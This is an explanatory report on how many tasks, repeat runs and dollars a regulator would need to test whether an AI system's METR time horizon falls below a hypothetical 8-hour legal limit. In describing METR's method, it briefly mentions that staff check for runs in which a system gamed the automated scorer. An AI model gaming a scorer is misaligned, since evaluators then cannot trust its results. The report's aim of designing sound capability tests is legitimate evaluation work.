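# How many tasks, repeat runs and dollars it takes to tell whether an AI system's time horizon is above or below a legal limit

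## What a time horizon is and what the test has to decide

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the task. METR, a research non-profit, devised the measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) applied it to systems released between 2019 and 2025 and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months, from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3.

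Legislators can make sense of hours of human work, but usually not of a percentage on a benchmark. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit METR's chart of horizons with helping to spur advocacy for a slowdown in AI development. Such advocacy could lead to a law that restricts, licenses or forbids systems whose horizon reaches some number of hours. The law would need a test of whether a system's horizon is above or below that limit, and the design of the test depends on how METR estimates horizons.

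### How METR measures a horizon

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and times them. A typical task gets about four timed attempts, called baselines. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (for four attempts, the fourth root of the product of their times), which a single very slow attempt affects less than an ordinary average. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, METR has no usable baseline for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate instead.

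METR then connects the AI model to a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. It runs the model independently six times on each task, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores each run. If the score is a matter of degree, METR sets a threshold at human performance, so every run counts as a pass or a fail. Staff also check for runs in which the system gamed the scorer.

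The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and fails. METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones, and it plots success against the logarithm of task length, so that going from 1 hour to 2 counts as the same step as going from 4 hours to 8. If *p* is the probability that the system completes a task of length *t*, the model is

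$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

The left side is the log-odds of success. On the right, *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero, so *p* is one half. The slope *b* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles.

Kwa and colleagues report that horizons at 80% success are roughly five times shorter than horizons at 50%. The log-odds of success are 0 at 50% and ln 4, or 1.39, at 80%. A factor of five is 2.32 doublings, so the log-odds typically fall by about 0.6 each time task length doubles. At this shallow slope, a system with a 50% horizon of 4 hours completes 65% of 2-hour tasks, 35% of 8-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks.

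Anyone who takes a slope from METR's publications has to convert it to a per-doubling figure by multiplying it by ln 2, or about 0.69. In a March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR (2026) writes the same curve with natural logarithms, as Kwa and colleagues do, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling appears there as about 0.86. The number of tasks a test needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the slope, so a designer who mistook 0.86 for a per-doubling figure would plan for about half the tasks required.

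METR's headline method fits a separate slope to each system, and that slope can be far from the one found when all systems share a slope. The horizons that METR gives for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.41, against a shared slope of about 0.58. METR attributes much of the flattening to failures on very easy tasks, which a logistic curve can fit only by becoming flatter. When METR held out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted the results on it, the shared slope did better than every alternative it tried. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison and found that the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. They also found that difficulty rises close to a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. The formula is therefore a fair description around 8 hours,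 at least on the tasks that exist.

All the calculations that follow assume a shared slope of 0.6. This slightly overstates how well the test can tell systems apart. If the true slope were 0.41, the system with a 4-hour horizon would complete 40% of 8-hour tasks instead of 35%, and would be harder to distinguish from one that completes 50%.

### The tasks behind the number

The current suite, which METR (2026) released in January 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The tasks range from about a second to just under 30 hours of human work. The suite combines 66 single-step actions that take less than a minute, such as picking out which file is a shell script; 157 tasks from HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that mostly take minutes to hours; and 5 research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench that METR rates at 8 hours each. When fitting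 the curve, METR gives each task less weight the larger its family, so twenty variants of one puzzle do not count as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

Most of this suite is of little help for a limit of several hours. Only 31 tasks take 8 hours or more. METR timed people on 5 of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

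### What a horizon is not

The hours in a time horizon are hours of human work. The term sounds like the length of time for which an AI system can work alone, so a drafter could easily write the wrong quantity into a statute. METR answers that reading on its page with "No". In a later METR post, one of the original paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a system can replace with a 50% success rate, and adds that systems are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve.

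Suppose a law barred any system "able to operate autonomously for more than 8 hours". It would cover a trivial program that checks a mailbox every minute for a month, but not a system that does a full day's programming in ninety minutes and then stops.

A system can also complete some tasks longer than its horizon. o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, succeeded at several tasks that take people more than 4 hours, which is expected when the success rate falls slowly with task length. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a short summary by a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the figure as based on "the longest task that the model can complete". Taken literally, that description would put a system over an 8-hour limit after one success at an 8-hour task.

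A system's horizon also depends on the kind of work. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon as the task length at which average success, over tasks drawn from a given distribution, equals one half. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, it measured horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. A statute that set a limit in hours would have to specify the tasks, or the limit would be undefined.

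### Where a legal limit might come from

Existing rules mostly set thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, objects that much of an agent's ability to reason and plan now comes from computation during use, which a training threshold does not count. He proposes limiting the number of consecutive actions an agent may take before a human intervenes. The regulator could allow sequences one action longer if there is good evidence that all sequences of a given length carry very low risk. Developers would file the list of permitted actions, the "autonomy limit" and their safety evidence, and an authority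 would decide whether to allow deployment.

This is a limit on use, and a counter inside the agent can enforce it. A limit on time horizon concerns what a system can do, which a counter can't measure. The two limits would also classify systems differently, since an agent that needs few actions for a long task could have a high time horizon and stay within a tight cap on actions.

Anthony Aguirre's proposal in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, is closer to a rule about capability. He would impose the heaviest liability, with no need to prove fault, on systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and high intelligence. A developer could escape it by making an affirmative case that the system is weak, narrow or passive, or that its safety is otherwise assured. Licences would be tiered by capability. The chapter's numerical caps are still on compute (10^27 operations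 in total and 10^20 per second), which Aguirre concedes is a proxy for capability, itself a proxy for risk. A limit on time horizon would avoid using compute as a proxy for capability, at least for software work, and would be one way to define "weak" numerically.

Neither Osogami's discussion of existing regulation nor Aguirre's chapter cites a law that limits time horizon. This is weak evidence that none exists, since neither author was looking for one. The example below uses a hypothetical limit of 8 hours, roughly a working day.

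### The question the test answers

A system's true horizon is the value that an unlimited supply of tasks from the same source would give, so nobody can observe it. A test estimates it with some chance error, and the designer has to decide what to presume when the estimate doesn't clearly show whether the horizon is above or below the limit.

The test starts from the assumption that the system's time horizon is at or above 8 hours, and the regulator clears the system only if the test rejects that assumption. Aguirre's affirmative case puts the burden of proof in the same place. A small test then clears almost no systems, so a developer who wants clearance has a reason to pay for a larger one. If the law instead presumed that a system was below the limit, a developer would do best with the smallest test allowed, because ten tasks would seldom prove anything and the system would pass for lack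 of evidence. Some harmless systems will fail under the rule used here, which is easier to defend if the limit guards against something grave than if it is a matter of paperwork.

The test can go wrong in two ways. A *false clearance* is certifying a system as below the limit when it is at or above it. A *false alarm* is failing to certify a system that is below the limit. The *power* of the test is the probability that it clears a system a stated distance below the limit, so the false-alarm rate at that distance is one minus the power. This report uses a false-clearance rate of at most 5% and a power of 80% throughout. Both figures are conventions from applied statistics, and there is no special reason to use them for AI. A legislator who thought a single false clearance could be disastrous would want a rate much lower than 5%, which would require more tasks.

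Distances from the limit are easiest to measure in doublings, because the curve uses that scale. The standard error of the estimate, *s*, is the typical size of its chance error, also in doublings. If the errors follow a bell curve, the test holds false clearances to 5% by clearing a system only when its estimated horizon is at least 1.64*s* below the limit. The 5% rate applies to a system whose true horizon is exactly at the 8-hour limit, and the rate is lower for systems above it. For 80% power, the true horizon must be another 0.84*s* lower, or about 2.5*s* below the limit.

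The *unresolved band* is the range of horizons between that point and the limit, where the test cannot keep both errors small. The whole band lies below the limit because the starting assumption protects against false clearance, so the systems the test may fail to clear there are legal. Adding tasks narrows the band but never closes it, because a system one minute under the limit behaves almost exactly like a system at the limit, and the test will clear it about 5% of the time.

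From here on, the examples are four systems with true horizons of 4 hours, 5 h 20 min, 6 h 24 min and 7 h 16 min. All four are below the limit, so a perfect test would clear them. The table gives their success rates on 8-hour tasks, at a slope of 0.6, and their chances of clearance in a test with a standard error of 0.4 doublings. This test is somewhat more precise than METR's published estimates, whose intervals often extend to a factor of two either way. The test clears a system whose estimated horizon is below about 5 h 4 min.

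| True horizon | Times below the limit | Distance in doublings | Success on 8-hour tasks | Chance of clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 2 | 1.00 | 35% | 80% |
| 5 h 20 min | 1.5 | 0.58 | 41% | 43% |
| 6 h 24 min | 1.25 | 0.32 | 45% | 20% |
| 7 h 16 min | 1.1 | 0.14 | 48% | 10% |
| 8 h (at the limit) | 1 | 0 | 50% | 5% |

Only the 4-hour system has a good chance of passing this test. The system at 5 h 20 min fails more often than it passes, even though its horizon is a third below the limit. The system at 7 h 16 min completes 48% of 8-hour tasks, compared with 50% for a system at the limit. To pass it four times in five, the test would need a standard error of about 0.055 doublings, or 4% of the horizon.

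## How many tasks are needed as the system nears the limit

The simplest test of an 8-hour limit uses only tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours. A system exactly at the limit completes half of them, by the definition of the time horizon, and a system below the limit completes fewer. The regulator runs the system once on each task, counts the successes, and clears the system if the count is low enough.

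A system at the limit has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task. It fails four tasks out of four about 6% of the time, which is more than the 5% allowed for false clearance, so a four-task test can't clear any system. It fails five out of five about 3% of the time, so a five-task test can clear a system, but only one that fails every task. The 4-hour system does that about 11% of the time, and a system would need a horizon of about 14 minutes to be cleared 80% of the time. The five-task example is relevant in practice because METR has timed people on only five of its tasks of 8 hours or more.

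### Deriving the count

If a system's horizon is *d* doublings below the limit, its log-odds of success on tasks as long as the limit are −*bd*, where *b* is the slope. Near 50%, the logistic curve is almost straight, and one unit of log-odds changes the success rate by about 25 percentage points. The system's success rate is therefore about *bd*/4 below 50%. For the 4-hour system, this is 0.6 × 1/4, or 15 points (the exact curve gives 14.6).

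The test has to detect this shortfall despite chance error. If a system's true success rate is 50%, its observed rate on *n* tasks has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*, which is 5 percentage points with 100 tasks and 2.5 with 400. The square root arises because good and bad luck partly cancel across tasks.

A system a little below the limit has a chance error of nearly the same size, so the margins for 5% false clearance and 80% power are the same as before, 1.64 and 0.84 standard errors. The shortfall must therefore equal about 2.49 standard errors:

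$$\frac{bd}{4} = 2.49 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{24.7}{b^2 d^2}$$

Running each task more than once reduces the number of tasks needed, by an amount that depends on the correlation between runs. With one run per task and a slope of 0.6, the four example systems need the following tests.

| True horizon | Distance in doublings | Shortfall from 50% | Pass mark | Tasks needed |
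|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 1.00 | 15 points | 40.1% | 69 |
| 5 h 20 min | 0.58 | 8.8 points | 44.2% | 201 |
| 6 h 24 min | 0.32 | 4.8 points | 46.8% | 663 |
| 7 h 16 min | 0.14 | 2.1 points | 48.6% | 3,633 |

In the smallest of these tests, the regulator clears a system that completes 27 or fewer of the 69 tasks. Using the exact curve instead of the straight line adds about two tasks to each count.

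Because *d* is squared, halving the distance to the limit quadruples the number of tasks needed. Testing a system at 5 h 39 min, half a doubling below the limit, takes 275 tasks, and testing one at 6 h 44 min, a quarter of a doubling below, takes 1,099. For a system five minutes under the limit, the formula gives about 300,000.

Reducing the rate of false clearances from 5% to 1% raises the number of tasks needed from 69 to 112, and reducing it to 0.1% raises the number to 172. Making false clearances fifty times rarer therefore takes about two and a half times as many tasks, a smaller increase than halving the system's distance from the limit would require.

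A limit based on a higher success rate also takes more tasks to test. If the law used the 80% horizon, the exact calculation for a factor of two would give about 86 tasks instead of 71. For a 99% horizon, it would give more than 1,100. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would take many more tasks.

### The standard formula gives the same answer

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual sample-size calculation for evaluations of language models. He wants to know how many questions it takes to tell two models, A and B, apart:

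$$n = V\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta}{\delta}\right)^2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad V = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}$$

Here δ is the difference in average score that the evaluation should detect, and the two *z* terms are the multiples of the standard error that correspond to the chosen error rates. *V*, the variance of the score difference on a single question, has three parts. ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' underlying success rates. Each σ² is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, and *K* is the number of answers per question.

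A test against a legal limit compares one system, A, with a fixed 50% success rate, so B's terms drop out and ω² becomes the variance of A's success rates across tasks. With one run per task, ω² + σ² is the variance of a pass-or-fail score, which is 1/4 when the success rate is near one half. The test protects against error in only one direction, so 1.64 replaces Miller's 1.96. Substituting δ = *bd*/4 gives 24.7/(*b*²*d*²) again. With the two-sided 1.96, the 4-hour system would need 87 tasks.

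Miller's worked example needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points. On 8-hour tasks, a 3-point difference corresponds to a horizon 0.2 doublings, or 13%, below the limit, and the formula here gives about 1,700 tasks. Miller's example needs fewer because he assumes that scores don't vary from run to run and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. When two models tend to fail the same questions, the choice of questions affects both scores similarly, and comparing the models question by question removes that shared effect.

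Kwa and colleagues note that errors in METR's horizon estimates are also highly correlated across systems, because a draw of unusually easy tasks raises every system's estimate. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post of April 2026, calls METR's confidence intervals far too wide. In a reply, a member of METR's staff agrees that the intervals are large but says that differences between models are generally significant.

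A certification test can't use this method because it compares a system with a limit in hours, so the result still depends on which tasks happened to be drawn. If a law instead forbade systems more capable than a named model, testers could run both on the same tasks and would need fewer of them. But the limit would no longer be in hours, and the regulator would have to keep the named model available for as long as the law stood.

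### The power curve

A power curve gives the chance that a test clears a system at each true horizon. The next table shows the curves for the four tests above and adds two systems outside the range of the examples.

| True horizon | 69 tasks | 201 tasks | 663 tasks | 3,633 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 h | 97% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| 4 h | 80% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| 5 h 20 min | 42% | 80% | >99% | >99% |
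| 6 h 24 min | 20% | 39% | 80% | >99% |
| 7 h 16 min | 10% | 14% | 28% | 80% |
| 8 h (at the limit) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 9 h | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% | <0.1% |

The 69-task test has a standard error of 0.40 doublings, about the precision assumed in the first table of clearance chances, so its column matches that table to within one point, the difference being due to rounding. The test works well for a system with a 3-hour time horizon.

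A larger test mostly helps systems just below the limit. Going from 69 to 663 tasks raises the 6 h 24 min system's chance of passing from 20% to 80% but barely changes the result for a 3-hour system. The regulator gains little in absolute terms on systems above the limit, since a 9-hour system already has less than a 2% chance of passing the smallest test.

The designer has to choose the number of tasks before knowing how close the system's true horizon is to the limit, and the number needed depends heavily on that distance. In METR's post on the limits of the measure, one of the original METR paper's main authors writes that he has no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For a four-in-five chance of showing that the model is under an 8-hour limit, 48 tasks would be enough if its horizon is 3.5 hours, but about 770 would be needed if it is 6.5 hours.

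### How far the slope can be off

The slope is squared in the formula too, and a designer knows it less well than the limit. If it is 0.4 and not 0.6, every count rises by a factor of 2.25:

| True horizon | Tasks at slope 0.6 | Tasks at slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 69 | 155 |
| 5 h 20 min | 201 | 452 |
| 6 h 24 min | 663 | 1,491 |
| 7 h 16 min | 3,633 | 8,175 |

The calculation that gave the average slope of 0.6 works for any pair of 50% and 80% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that the ratio between the two horizons ranges from 4 to 6, which gives slopes from 0.69 down to 0.54. METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices fits the same Claude Opus 4.6 runs in several ways, and the slope depends on the fit. The uncorrected 80% horizons below are calculated from the percentage changes in the note.

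| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope | Tasks for a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own slope, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.41 | 146 |
| Its own slope, unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 51 min | 0.45 | 121 |
| Its own slope, corrected for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.53 | 86 |
| Slope shared by all systems | about 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 0.58 | 73 |

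The flattest and steepest fits to the same system's runs give test sizes that differ by a factor of two. Two things flatten the first fit, and they affect an 8-hour test differently.

One cause of the flattened curve is scattered failures on very easy tasks. When METR refitted the curve with every task under 15 minutes counted as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The refit implies a slope of at least about 0.64. A test made up of 8-hour tasks has no easy ones, so this flattening should not affect it.

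The other is error in the task lengths, which does carry over into the test. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Some tasks labelled 8 hours therefore really take 3 hours and others 20, and a system's success rate on such a mixture depends less sharply on its horizon. If the slope is 0.6 for true lengths, the noise METR estimates lowers it to about 0.5 for tasks with estimated lengths, and the number of tasks needed when the horizon is a factor of two from the limit rises from 69 to about 95. With four timed attempts per task, it rises to only about 73. METR's 0.6 comes from data that already include some of this noise, so the real effect is probably smaller. METR stresses that the correction in the table above is also uncertain, because it extrapolates from the effect of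 adding noise to the effect of removing it all.

For other kinds of work, the slope may be too low for any affordable test. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* treats human time as too weak a guide to difficulty when most systems' slopes are below 0.25, where doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. At a slope of 0.25, it would take almost 400 tasks to tell that a system's horizon is a factor of two from the limit. METR found higher slopes on competitive programming problems and very low slopes on questions about videos. On a set of difficult science questions, the slope fell as systems neared the top score.

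The number of tasks needed also depends on where the limit is set. A 15-minute limit would fall on the nearly flat stretch of the curve that Nguyen and Fithian found, where the most tasks are needed. If the slope there were 0.1, it would take about 2,500 tasks to detect that a system's horizon is a factor of two from the limit. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that the straight line may not continue for tasks longer than those in the present suite, so a regulator who set a 40-hour limit would have to measure the slope there before deciding how many tasks to use.

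*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) raises a more radical objection. It reanalyses METR's results with a Bayesian model and concludes that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. An 80% horizon can't be longer than the 50% horizon, and the published ones are only about five times shorter, so if the 50% figures are right, an error that large would mean the 80% figures are too long. If the true 80% horizons were ten times shorter than published, the slope would be near 0.25 and a test would need about six times as many tasks. The shared slope predicts held-out tasks well, which is evidence against a slope that low, but it would still be better to measure the slope at the limit in a pilot than to infer it from two published horizons.

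### What METR's intervals imply

The formula assumes an ideal test, but its results can be compared with METR's published intervals, which come from a real one. METR calculates each interval by resampling its data many times, choosing at random first among task families, then tasks, then runs, and refitting the curve each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It describes how much the estimate would vary if METR had started with a new set of tasks from the same source, which is the kind of error a certification test has to control.

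If errors follow a bell curve, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide. In its January 2026 release, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. That interval spans 2.10 doublings, so the standard error is 0.54 doublings. GPT-5, at 214 minutes with an interval from 117 to 480, has a standard error of 0.52 doublings. The table adds three earlier systems that METR measured on both its old suite of 170 tasks and its current suite of 228. The last column shows how many times shorter than the limit a system's horizon must be for a test of that precision to clear it 80% of the time.

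| System | Horizon and interval, current suite (minutes) | Standard error, old suite | Standard error, current suite | Factor resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 [32, 106] | 0.45 | 0.44 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 [58, 170] | 0.44 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 121 [74, 201] | 0.45 | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 214 [117, 480] | 0.52 | 0.52 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 [170, 729] | 0.90 | 0.54 | 2.5 |

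Under an 8-hour limit and the 5% rule, GPT-5 would pass because its estimate of 3 h 34 min is below the pass mark of about 4 h 25 min for its standard error. Claude Opus 4.5 would fail because its estimate of 5 h 20 min is above its pass mark of about 4 h 20 min. If its true horizon were 5 h 20 min, a test with the same standard error would pass it only 29% of the time.

These figures predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20%. The intervals are also lopsided. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends 1.19 doublings above the estimate and 0.91 below it, and showing that a system is under the limit depends on the upper side. Judged by that side alone, the suite can distinguish horizons that differ by a factor of about 2.8.

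The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so we can use the same rule to calculate how much larger the suite would have to be. In the last two columns below, we assume that the added tasks have the same mix of lengths as the current ones.

| Factor below the limit | 8-hour tasks only | Multiple of METR's suite | Tasks in a suite like METR's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 1.8 | about 400 |
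| 1.5 | 201 | 5.2 | about 1,200 |
| 1.25 | 663 | 17 | about 3,900 |
| 1.1 | 3,633 | 94 | about 21,400 |

The METR author who couldn't choose between 3.5 and 6.5 hours also thinks it makes little sense to care whether a system is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The table shows that METR would need nearly a hundred suites to detect a 10% difference from a fixed limit.

### Why a spread-out suite does worse

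A suite like METR's needs about six times as many tasks as the formula implies. At a slope of 0.6, 39 tasks of the ideal length, run once each, would give a standard error of 0.54. METR used 228 tasks, with several runs of each, to get the same standard error.

Most of the gap comes from tasks whose outcome is nearly certain. The information a pass-or-fail result gives about the horizon is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success, so it is highest at 50%. For a system with a horizon of 5 h 20 min, a one-minute task gives about 3% as much information as a task at the horizon, and a 15-minute task about 25%. The forum post makes the same point about Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than 4 minutes. Those 82 tasks give about as much information as six tasks with a 50% chance of success. METR had good reason to include them,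 since it wanted a single scale from GPT-2 to the newest systems, but a test at one limit doesn't need them.

When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, it increased the total number of tasks by 34%. By the square-root rule, this should have cut Claude Opus 4.5's standard error from 0.90 to 0.78. The standard error instead fell to 0.54, the drop the rule would predict for a suite 2.8 times as large. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more had risen from 14 to 31, or 2.2 times as many. GPT-5's standard error hardly changed, perhaps because the new tasks also raised its estimated horizon by 55%, closer to the lengths at which the suite has few tasks. The rule is a rough guide when the mix of tasks changes along with their number.

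A second task from the same family adds less information than an unrelated one would, so a bank with several tasks per family needs more tasks. Miller gives a standard error that accounts for this clustering, and on real evaluations he found it was 1.1 to 3 times the one that treats questions as independent. The number of questions needed grows with the square of that ratio, so it rises by a factor of 1.2 to 9. With three tasks per family and a correlation of 0.3 between their outcomes, the 4-hour system needs 110 tasks instead of 69. Drawing every task from a different family would keep the number at 69.

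## Choosing how long the test tasks should be

The ideal tests in the last section use only tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours. Few such tasks with measured lengths exist, so a regulator will want to know how much worse a test is with shorter tasks, and whether longer ones would help.

### Why tasks near the limit work best

Toxicologists have long had the same problem. To find the dose of a poison that kills half the insects exposed to it, they fit an S-shaped curve like METR's, with dose in place of task length. Each insect gives one yes-or-no result, and the experimenter has to choose the doses. Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues (2006), in *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, review the theory of how to choose them. Applied to a time horizon, their formula gives the information in a single run as

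$$I = b^2\,p(1-p)$$

where *b* is the slope and *p* is the system's chance of completing the task. With *n* tasks run once each, the standard error of the horizon is 1/√(*nI*). If the slope is known, the best plan is to use only tasks that the system completes half the time. Biedermann, Dette and Zhu, in *Compound Optimal Designs for Percentile Estimation in Dose-Response Models*, credit C. F. Jeff Wu with first working out, in 1988, the best design for locating a single point on such a curve.

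Small departures from the ideal length reduce a task's information only slightly. At a slope of 0.6, a task half or twice as long as the system's horizon gives 92% as much information as a task at the horizon. A task a quarter or four times as long as the horizon gives 71%, and one an eighth as long gives 49%.

The best doses depend on the curve that the experimenter is trying to measure. Khuri and colleagues call this the design dependence problem. Wu (1983), in *Efficient Model-Based Sequential Designs for Sensitivity Experiments*, proposed placing each new run at the current best estimate of the point of interest. In his simulations of 12 to 35 runs, this method needed 25% to 60% fewer runs than the nearest competing methods.

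METR doesn't know a new system's horizon in advance, so it can't be sure which task lengths will measure it best. A regulator mostly avoids this problem because the law sets the limit, which is 8 hours here. Systems with horizons near 8 hours are the hardest to classify, and 8-hour tasks are the best ones for testing them. If a system's horizon is 1 hour, 8-hour tasks give a poor estimate of it but are good for showing that it is below 8 hours. Eleven of these tasks are enough to show this four times in five.

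### Testing at a quarter of the limit

Timing people on 2-hour tasks is quicker than on 8-hour tasks. If each halving of task length adds 0.6 to a system's log-odds of success, a system exactly at the 8-hour limit completes 77% of 2-hour tasks, and a system with a 4-hour time horizon completes 65%. The regulator can therefore test whether a system's success rate on 2-hour tasks is below 77%. To keep false clearances to 5%, it would give the system 80 tasks and clear it if it completes at most about 69% of them. This test clears the 4-hour system 80% of the time.

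With 8-hour tasks, the same calculation gives 71 tasks. The test with 2-hour tasks needs nine more, but the time a human would need to do all the tasks falls from 568 hours to 160.

The table extends the comparison to other task lengths. The last column gives the *effective limit*, the horizon that would act as the limit in a very large test if the true slope were 0.5 but the regulator had assumed 0.6.

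| Task length | Success of a system at the limit | Success of the 4-hour system | Tasks needed | Effective limit if the slope is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 95% | 92% | 265 | 16.0 h |
| 30 min | 92% | 86% | 162 | 13.9 h |
| 1 h | 86% | 77% | 107 | 12.1 h |
| 2 h | 77% | 65% | 80 | 10.6 h |
| 4 h | 65% | 50% | 69 | 9.2 h |
| 8 h | 50% | 35% | 71 | 8.0 h |
| 16 h | 35% | 23% | 86 | 7.0 h |

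Telling two systems apart takes slightly fewer 4-hour tasks than 8-hour tasks, because the length that requires the fewest tasks lies between the two systems' horizons. The number needed rises quickly as tasks get shorter than 2 hours, because both systems complete nearly all of them.

The effective limit is the main drawback of short tasks. A system at the limit completes half of all 8-hour tasks whatever the slope. The figure of 77% for 2-hour tasks is a prediction, and it holds only if the slope is 0.6. If the tasks are *k* doublings shorter than the limit *L*, the regulator assumes a slope *b*₀ and the true slope is *b*, then

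$$\text{effective limit} = L \times 2^{\,k(b_0/b\,-\,1)}$$

For 2-hour tasks, *k* is 2. With a true slope of 0.5, the exponent is 0.4 and the limit rises from 8 to 10.6 hours. A system with a horizon of 9 or 10 hours would then count as legal, and no one could detect the mistake from its results.

A slope error of this size raises the false-clearance rate of the 80-task test from 5% to 21% for a system with a time horizon of exactly 8 hours. Adding tasks makes this worse. With 800 tasks, the test would clear that system about 80% of the time, because the slope error shifts the limit the test applies, and a more precise test more reliably places the system below that shifted limit.

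The possible slope error depends on which fit the regulator trusts. Kwa and colleagues' horizons imply slopes from 0.54 to 0.69, which would put the effective limit of the 2-hour test at 9 h 20 min for the lowest slope and 6 h 40 min for the highest. METR's headline fit for Claude Opus 4.6 has a slope of 0.41, which would put the limit at about 15 hours.

A cautious regulator could set the pass mark by assuming a slope of 0.5, at which a system at the limit would complete 73% of 2-hour tasks. If the slope is actually 0.6, this test needs 176 tasks to have an 80% chance of clearing the 4-hour system. That is more than twice as many tasks as before, but they still take less human working time than 71 tasks of 8 hours.

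The assumed shape of the curve limits how short the tasks can be. Wu notes that the logistic curve and its usual rivals agree closely where success rates are between 20% and 80%, but that their predictions differ greatly below 10% and above 90%. A system at the limit completes 77% of 2-hour tasks, which is within the range where the curves agree closely. It completes 86% of 1-hour tasks and 95% of 15-minute tasks, so the result of a test with 15-minute tasks would depend on which curve the regulator chose.

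### Whether short tasks predict long ones

Short tasks can also cause errors that have nothing to do with the shape of the curve. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount, but Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. By their estimate, moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

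This rules out very short tasks for an 8-hour limit. Suppose that 15-minute tasks are as hard as 30-minute tasks, and that the straight line holds above 30 minutes with a slope of exactly 0.6. A system at the limit then completes 92% of the 15-minute tasks instead of the predicted 95%. A system would need a 16-hour horizon to reach 95%, so the flat stretch alone would double the effective limit.

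Two-hour tasks are well past the flat stretch, which ends at 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian find a nearly straight-line relationship between 2 and 8 hours. For the most capable systems, their more flexible models give nearly the same success curves as the straight-line model. The 2-hour test may still be slightly too strict. A straight line fitted across the whole range averages the flat stretch with the steeper parts, so the slope above 30 minutes is probably somewhat steeper than the average. If it were 0.7, the test's effective limit would be 6.6 hours, and some systems within the legal limit would fail.

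Extrapolating from short tasks also requires the system under test to have the same slope as the earlier systems used to estimate it. METR's comparison of curve-fitting methods supports this assumption on average, because the more strongly METR pulled each system's slope towards the common average, the better it predicted results on unseen task families. METR's explanation is that estimating a separate slope for each system adds noise that outweighs the benefit.

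A regulator could therefore reasonably take the slope from earlier systems instead of estimating it from a few dozen runs of the new one. The evidence is weaker for the extrapolation that a 2-hour test needs, because METR scored predictions across the whole suite, and most of the suite's tasks are far shorter than 8 hours. A shared slope could predict better overall and still fit one system poorly on long tasks.

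Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon falls by 40% when METR leaves out the tasks whose content is public. METR traced the fall almost entirely to the five 8-hour tasks from RE-Bench. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the tasks, and METR thinks Opus 4.6 is especially good at problems where the goal is to optimise a measurable quantity.

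A test of 2-hour tasks could easily miss a gain concentrated in long tasks, and the limit should apply to systems with such gains. A test built around RE-Bench would have the opposite fault, since it would use skill at one kind of work to measure skill at 8-hour tasks in general.

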